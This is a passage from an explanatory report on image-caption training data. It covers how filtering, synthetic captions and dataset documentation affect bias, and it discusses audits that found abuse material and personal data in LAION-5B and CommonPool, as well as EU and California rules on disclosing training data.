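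Changing the proportions of the languages was more effective than adding data. Seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues repeated their captions until each language reached 1%, which meant using each Telugu caption about 28 times as often. Results improved considerably in these languages and got only slightly worse in common ones.

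*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 published models and also found that data mattered more than model size. Its two tests are narrower than the title suggests. In one, models recognise blond hair, which is hardest in images of blond men because most blond people in the test collection are women. In the other, they classify cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds, such as a country car on a city street. On the car test, a model's accuracy for its worst group correlated moderately with the size of its training data (0.41) but hardly at all with the model's size (0.05).

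The researchers attribute a gap of 25 points on the car test between two datasets of similar size to "curation alone". This claim is too strong, because the models trained on the two datasets also differed in other ways. Only seven of their comparisons varied the dataset while holding the model family, image resolution and patch size constant. Success on these tests also does not mean that a model has fewer stereotypes, since a model can be good at ignoring a misleading background and still associate one group of people with unpleasant words. The curated dataset DFN-5B gave the best average result for blond hair, but DFN data had the highest bias coefficient in the earlier comparison of 131 encoders.

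### Removing sexual and violent images

Developers usually remove sexual images from training data to stop a generator from producing them. This can also change which people it depicts, as OpenAI found while preparing DALL·E 2 in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes training two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on all the data and one without the images that OpenAI's filters had classed as sexual or violent. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

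OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters checked only the images, but they had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. The LAION classifier wrongly flagged many women's faces, which is consistent with both explanations.

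The word counts alone don't explain the change in the pictures of CEOs. Based on those counts, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. If women had made up 25% of the pictures of CEOs, that fall would have left them at about 23%. The filters may have removed pictures of businesswomen much more often than pictures of women in general, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it looked at, so the change could also be partly due to chance.

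To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave the remaining images different weights in training. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. There are now two cats for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the weight

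$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept the classifier that estimated this probability simple, because a very accurate one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as pictures of women. With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and the generator's pictures were closer to those of a generator trained on the unfiltered data.

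This method undoes only the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered version already drew too few female CEOs, and the weights were meant to reproduce its proportions. The weights also can't restore the variety lost with the deleted pictures, because they only make the model see the remaining ones more often. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says the company changed the filter itself for the next version. It relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic and hateful material, partly because the old filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

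Removing unsafe images from the training data doesn't reliably stop a generator from producing them either. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe, with categories including sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to produce unsafe pictures.

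| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing the unsafe images helped, but most of the problem remained. The same classifier had labelled the training images and the output, so unsafe training images that it missed might have caused the rest. To test this, the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the generator can combine harmless things it has learned into harmful pictures. Using a text encoder designed for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%.

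With the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures counted as unsafe whatever the training data contained. In this experiment, filtering therefore helped only with prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, or prompts similar to those. It had the most effect on nudity and sexual content and no clear effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on what a scene means than on any particular object in it.

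The benefit was also easy to lose. When the researchers trained the cleanest model further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the extra training made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it followed harmful prompts more successfully.

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no loss of quality, which they measured by how realistic and appealing the pictures were and how well they matched the prompts. These scores don't measure whether the filtered models drew fewer women, the side effect OpenAI had found. Most of the models trained on pictures made by other generators, with text that wasn't web alt-text. A version trained on 1.5 million real web images, also excluding any that the classifier flagged, had a higher rate of 23.1%.

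### Captions written by models

Developers can also replace web captions instead of choosing among them. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on detailed captions written by a model, and many developers now do something similar. A chat model or captioning program generates a new text for each image, called a synthetic caption, which is usually longer than the original. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), the original captions for half a million web images average 10.5 words, and the new paragraphs average 94.

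Developers differ in what they do with the original captions. The table compares the methods in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), *Nucleus-Image* (2026), *GPIC* (2026) and *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026).

| Source | Use of the original text | Resulting captions |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* | The captioning model sees the alt-text and the page title | A billion concise descriptions |
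| *Nucleus-Image* | The model sees the alt-text if it fits the image moderately well | Several per image, each with a record of its origin |
| *GPIC* | None | 1% keyword lists, 45% short, 45% medium, 9% long |
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | The model sees the original caption | The new text is used 80% of the time, in one of three lengths |

Without the original text, a captioning model can describe only what is visible. Given the photograph of the president from the HTML specification, it might write that a woman in a dark jacket is looking down at her desk. This adds her gender, which the alt-text left out, but loses the fact that she is the president. *CapsFusion* (2023) found that a model trained on synthetic captions tended to give generic answers, while the answers of one trained on the original captions contained more world knowledge. To address this, it used ChatGPT to merge the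 original and synthetic captions. *BLIP3-KALE* (2024) also combines facts from alt-text with synthetic descriptions, and models trained on the result did better than the baselines. But the dataset still contains invented details, especially for images with a lot of text.

Rewriting also moves decisions about what to mention from millions of web authors to the few people who write the instructions. For its billion captions, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* prompts the model to use brand names from the alt-text and to leave out anything it can't tell from the image with certainty. The brand-name rule keeps a shop's way of describing things, and the certainty rule resembles the museums' caution about naming a person's gender.

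The rules for judging captions also matter. For *GPIC*, people corrected machine-written captions for 1,520 images, and the developers used the corrected captions to compare captioning models on summary quality, counting, spatial relations, matching attributes to objects, and reading text. None of these scores specifically covers how a caption describes people, so a model that mentioned skin colour only for black people could do well on all five.

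*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* shows how much such rules can change descriptions of people. Its prompt asked for "plain, objective and scientific language" and no emotional descriptions. To choose a captioning model, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare captions under rules that penalised names, occupations, ages, nationalities and moral judgements unless the picture clearly showed them. News captions consist largely of such details. These rules would penalise the caption "terrorist", and also "BCCI president N Srinivasan" unless a name tag was visible.

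The rewritten captions rarely contain crime words, and their tone is mostly positive. The researchers think they are more positive than the alt-text partly because longer texts have more room for positive expressions. The captioning model's developers had also trained it to be safe and helpful, which makes slurs unlikely. This is an improvement over alt-text that insults people, but it also replaces the web's conventions with a company's idea of polite description. A positive description of a bombing wouldn't be more accurate than a grim one.

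Politer captions can keep the old imbalances. These captions still used crime words more often for men than for women. A model could learn that association even if the words are rare, though it would have fewer examples to learn from.

Synthetic captions could also still mention gender unevenly. Of the ten example descriptions in the paper, three call someone a man or a woman, and the rest say "person" or "individual". Ten examples are too few to show a pattern, but someone planning to train on such captions should check whether the model mentions gender more often for female doctors than for male ones. If it does, captions that say only "doctor" will again mostly describe men. Synthetic captions are also not always polite, as the flagged captions in LLaVA's training data show.

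For *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on different kinds of synthetic captions. Detailed, accurate captions made the generators follow prompts more closely, but often made the pictures less attractive and less varied. One possible reason is that users' prompts are much shorter than the captions, so the model has to fill in many details that its training text used to specify. Captions of random length avoided most of the loss, which supports the mixture of lengths in newer datasets. The researchers also varied the gender distribution in the captions, which shifted the bias of the generated pictures. Developers who rewrite captions therefore influence whom a generator draws, even if they only meant to make it follow prompts better.

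## What dataset documentation and disclosure rules reveal

Outsiders found most of the patterns described so far when they downloaded public datasets and counted what was in them. Dataset builders could report many of these patterns themselves, and some publish a standard document describing their data. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

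### LAION-5B's datasheet

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a sheet that gives its operating limits. The questions cover why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others may use it for and who maintains it. Schuhmann and colleagues published a datasheet for LAION-5B in 2022, with 59 questions and answers. The table compares some of their answers with later findings, two of which concern the closely related datasets LAION-400M and CommonPool.

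| Subject | LAION's answer | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive material | Present; safety tags help but are imperfect | About two thirds of the English captions flagged as hateful came with images rated safe |
| Whether the selection is representative | 5.8 billion of more than 50 billion images, with no comparison | In CommonPool, CLIP-filtering kept 48% of English captions and about 20% of others |
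| Groups of people | No labels, though users may be able to infer them | In LAION-400M, crime words were 3.9 times as likely for people labelled Middle Eastern as for White people |
| Confidential information | Possible | Someone found their own medical records |
| Permitted use | Research only, never in a product as it stands | Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen on parts of it |
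| Child sexual abuse | No mention | More than 1,000 images |

LAION warned of most of these problems in advance but gave almost no figures, so readers couldn't tell which were common. The paper is also inconsistent about the safety tags. In the datasheet, Schuhmann and colleagues advise against relying on the tags to make the data safe for products, but in a later appendix they write that the tags filter out almost all unsafe results.

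Some gaps come from the form itself, which has no question about who wrote the captions or why. The closest one is about who took part in collecting the data and what they earned, and LAION answered that its volunteers had worked for free. That question suits a dataset like COCO, whose builders hired people to write captions, but the people who wrote scraped alt-text never knew they were contributing to a dataset. The form also includes a question about whether any information is missing from individual entries. LAION answered "No", although its pipeline had discarded the web page around every image.

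The form also has no question about how often captions mention gender or race for different groups, or about whose pictures a filter discards. LAION couldn't have known why each author wrote a caption, but it could have listed the websites that supplied the most pairs, since Buschek and Thorp later counted them from the published links.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The first known warning about child abuse material in LAION-5B came in August 2022. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, someone reported a suspicious example to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Later, the AI researcher Alex Champandard found an entry whose Spanish caption seemed to describe the exploitation of a child. He told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who was already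 studying how people could misuse image generators.

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported on a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers mainly used hashing, which matches images' digital fingerprints against those of known abuse images, so they didn't have to look at the pictures. They found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). That is roughly one confirmed image in six million entries, but the true number is probably higher because the Stanford group checked only a subset of the files (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

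LAION immediately took its datasets offline, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION worked on it for eight months with the Stanford group and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain. These partners supplied lists of fingerprints, and LAION removed thousands of links that matched them. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and the images themselves may have stayed on the web.

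Models already trained on the old data didn't change either. Thiel praised the cleaned version but wanted developers to withdraw the affected models too. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, though it couldn't recall the copies people had made.

According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought that the images were probably helping generators produce harmful pictures and that some victims appeared repeatedly. It is hard to say how much the images contributed. Judging by Friedrich and colleagues' later experiment, retraining on clean data would probably have reduced the risk without removing it.

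### Personal information in CommonPool

CommonPool's builders also published a datasheet warning that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. To measure how much, Hong, Hutson and colleagues, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), downloaded the small version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% of the full dataset, in April 2025. One program extracted the text inside the images, another flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers, and the researchers checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

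To estimate the number of résumés, for example, Hong and colleagues began with a keyword search, which found 3,634 images they could download. Of these, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that weren't obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 whose LinkedIn profile or other public page matched the document on at least three details. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They report the lower end, which also leaves out anyone they couldn't find online.

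They also found captions, or text inside images, that gave someone's full name together with their sexual orientation (22 cases), religion (42) or race or ethnicity (81). Many came from news sites. One caption named a high school student at a queer event who had submitted the photograph for an article about it. The student presumably agreed to appear in the article, but in the dataset the caption links the student's name and face to a sexual identity without the article around it.

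DataComp's download program blurs faces by default, using a free face detector. To find faces it had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the free detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. At that rate, 12.8 billion images would include about 109 million with missed faces, with a confidence interval of 100 to 119 million.

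The number is so large mainly because the dataset is large, not because the detector is especially bad. In a test by CommonPool's builders, the detector found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for Rekognition. The 854 images are fewer than one in 20 of those in which Rekognition detected a face. Most of the missed faces had an area of less than 400 pixels, so they would often be hard to recognise. But some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published face locations then make it easy to cut out every face the detector did find.

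Text filters fail for different reasons. CommonPool's builders screened captions for offensive language, which doesn't catch an ordinary sentence about a named person. A filter for personal details would do better, but much of this information isn't in the captions. The program that Hong and colleagues used flagged about 3.3 million names in the text inside images, compared with 1.3 million in captions. Many of these flags were wrong, and the program also mistook random digits for identity numbers. Deleting every flagged pair would remove many harmless ones and still miss details that don't follow a recognisable pattern.

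### Dead links and closed datasets

Hong and colleagues couldn't download 21.4% of the images in their sample of CommonPool, although every link had worked when DataComp's builders made the dataset two years earlier. If links keep failing at that rate, about half of them will be dead six years after the dataset's creation. In September 2022, about a year after LAION-400M's release, 90.7% of its pairs were still available.

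Missing pages caused 35% of the failures. In another 19%, the website refused access. A few of these images still opened in a browser, so some websites were blocking only the download program. Some of the decay therefore reflects the wishes of website owners, many of whom have restricted scraping since 2023.

The captions remain in the published files when the images disappear, so anyone can exactly repeat a count of words but not a count of the people shown with those words. The lost images had slightly more detected faces and slightly higher CLIP scores than the rest. These differences are too small to invalidate an audit, but they could matter for a group with only a few hundred pictures.

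Outsiders can't audit the captions in private datasets, such as OpenAI's or WebLI. Only disclosure laws require developers to publish anything about this data.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is the form they must fill in. They report whether they trained on fewer than a million images, a million to a billion, or more than a billion. They must name the large public datasets they used and describe what they scraped from the web, including the languages and types of site. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, though smaller companies can give a shorter list.

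One of the Commission's stated purposes is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, so they can prevent discrimination. But developers must report the demographic makeup of the overall data only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. They don't have to report the exact mix of sources. The section on synthetic data excludes image descriptions written by AI, so a developer could replace every scraped caption with an AI-written one without reporting it in that section.

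The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. It requires only a "high-level summary" of the training data, including when the developer collected the data and whether any of it is synthetic. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law specifies no penalties or enforcement procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met the deadline, according to Mondaq's *California's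 AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*, while xAI sued the state, arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

Compliance in Europe was slower at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running count by their research group, the AI Accountability Lab, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that the group thinks are missing one. It also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. Summaries are graded on transparency and usefulness, and the best grades go mostly to small European developers and open projects. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The grades measure how well a summary informs people with rights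 in the data, such as copyright holders, so a high grade doesn't mean that the data is balanced.

### What developers have published

Three summaries show how much developers reveal about captions: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) and Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). All three companies report more than a billion images.

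| Developer | Text paired with images | Sites scraped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Crawled "captions, alt text" and similar text; unnamed public image-text datasets | Types of site, such as research repositories and document-sharing services |
| Microsoft | Crawled alt-text; captions written by other models | Types of site and common country codes |
| Midjourney | "Image captions" from unnamed sources | ".com, .org, and .net" |

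OpenAI's summary confirms that the training data for a leading chat model still includes scraped alt-text. It doesn't disclose how much OpenAI used, or whether the model's vision component learned from it through contrastive training.

Microsoft gives the most detail in its summary. Its crawl is weighted towards a few large social platforms and image hosts, and it filtered the images for "aesthetics" as well as safety. All the text is in English, although the images come from many countries, presumably because models rewrote or replaced non-English captions. Microsoft had models write new captions partly to "avoid sensitive content", which meant deciding what captions should mention. The summary doesn't explain what counted as sensitive, and a rule against slurs would have very different effects from a rule against mentioning race or disability.

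Midjourney reports more than a billion images but fewer than a billion tokens of text, which is less than one token per image. A token is usually a word or part of one, so either most of the images had no caption or Midjourney didn't count the captions as text.

Disclosures under the California law are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs, names no dataset and doesn't mention captions. It refers readers to the company's system cards for more information, but the training data section of the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists much the same broad categories, such as data from the internet, partners and users.

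None of the three EU summaries in the table lists individual websites, although the template requires it. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the same omission across the summaries found by August. It also reports that most developers who used Common Crawl didn't say which snapshots they used, so outsiders can't look up the pages.

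### Would a complete summary be enough?

If developers filled in every field, the list of domains would be the most useful for studying captions. Outsiders could estimate how much of the text came from shops, stock agencies or news sites, and read examples of alt-text on those sites. They could also audit any public dataset a developer named. The description of languages might show a strong preference for English, one of the patterns auditors found in CLIP filtering.

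Even a complete summary wouldn't show which words accompany which people. Suppose two developers use the same billion pictures from the same websites. The first keeps the original captions, which mention gender for 40% of the female doctors and 3% of the male ones. The second has a model rewrite the captions so that they mention everyone's gender. When asked for "a doctor", a generator trained on the first set would probably draw more men than one trained on the second, yet the two summaries could be identical. A summary also wouldn't show which people are described with crime words, whether harmless pictures have hateful captions, or whether filters reject one group's pictures more often than another's.

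This isn't surprising, since the template mainly serves copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the training set, and the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. But developers could publish figures about captions without revealing their sources. For example, they could report the share of women in pictures of each of a few hundred occupations, separately for pictures whose captions do and don't contain gender words. The figures would depend on an imperfect gender classifier, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's count, but they would still show more about likely stereotypes than anything the EU template requires.

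### The case for and against open data

Thiel could search LAION-5B for abuse images only because LAION had published the dataset's links. Developers with private datasets may run the same check, but outsiders cannot verify it. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI says only that its measures against illegal content "may include" matching fingerprints.

Open release also does harm that a later correction can't undo. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the 2025 audit, and no one can make them delete their copies. The builders of LAION-5B and CommonPool intended them for research, but released the links and captions under a licence that permits commercial use. LAION's public search page let people look for their own pictures, but could also help someone gather information about another person. When the person with the medical records asked for the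 records to be removed, one of LAION's developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs could make developers more secretive for fear of lawsuits, though they note that many already disclose little. Secrecy would stop strangers from downloading the résumés and faces, but a private training set scraped from the same web probably contains similar material.

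Outsiders could check a dataset without its owner giving everyone a copy. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels for LAION-400M only to researchers who accept certain terms. A developer could similarly let approved auditors search its captions and images on its own computers and publish only the totals. Such access would have been enough for most of the counts from LAION and CommonPool, and the auditors could also have matched the images against the fingerprints of known abuse material. It would work less well for questions nobody has thought of yet. It would also work only if the developer couldn't choose the auditors or block their results.
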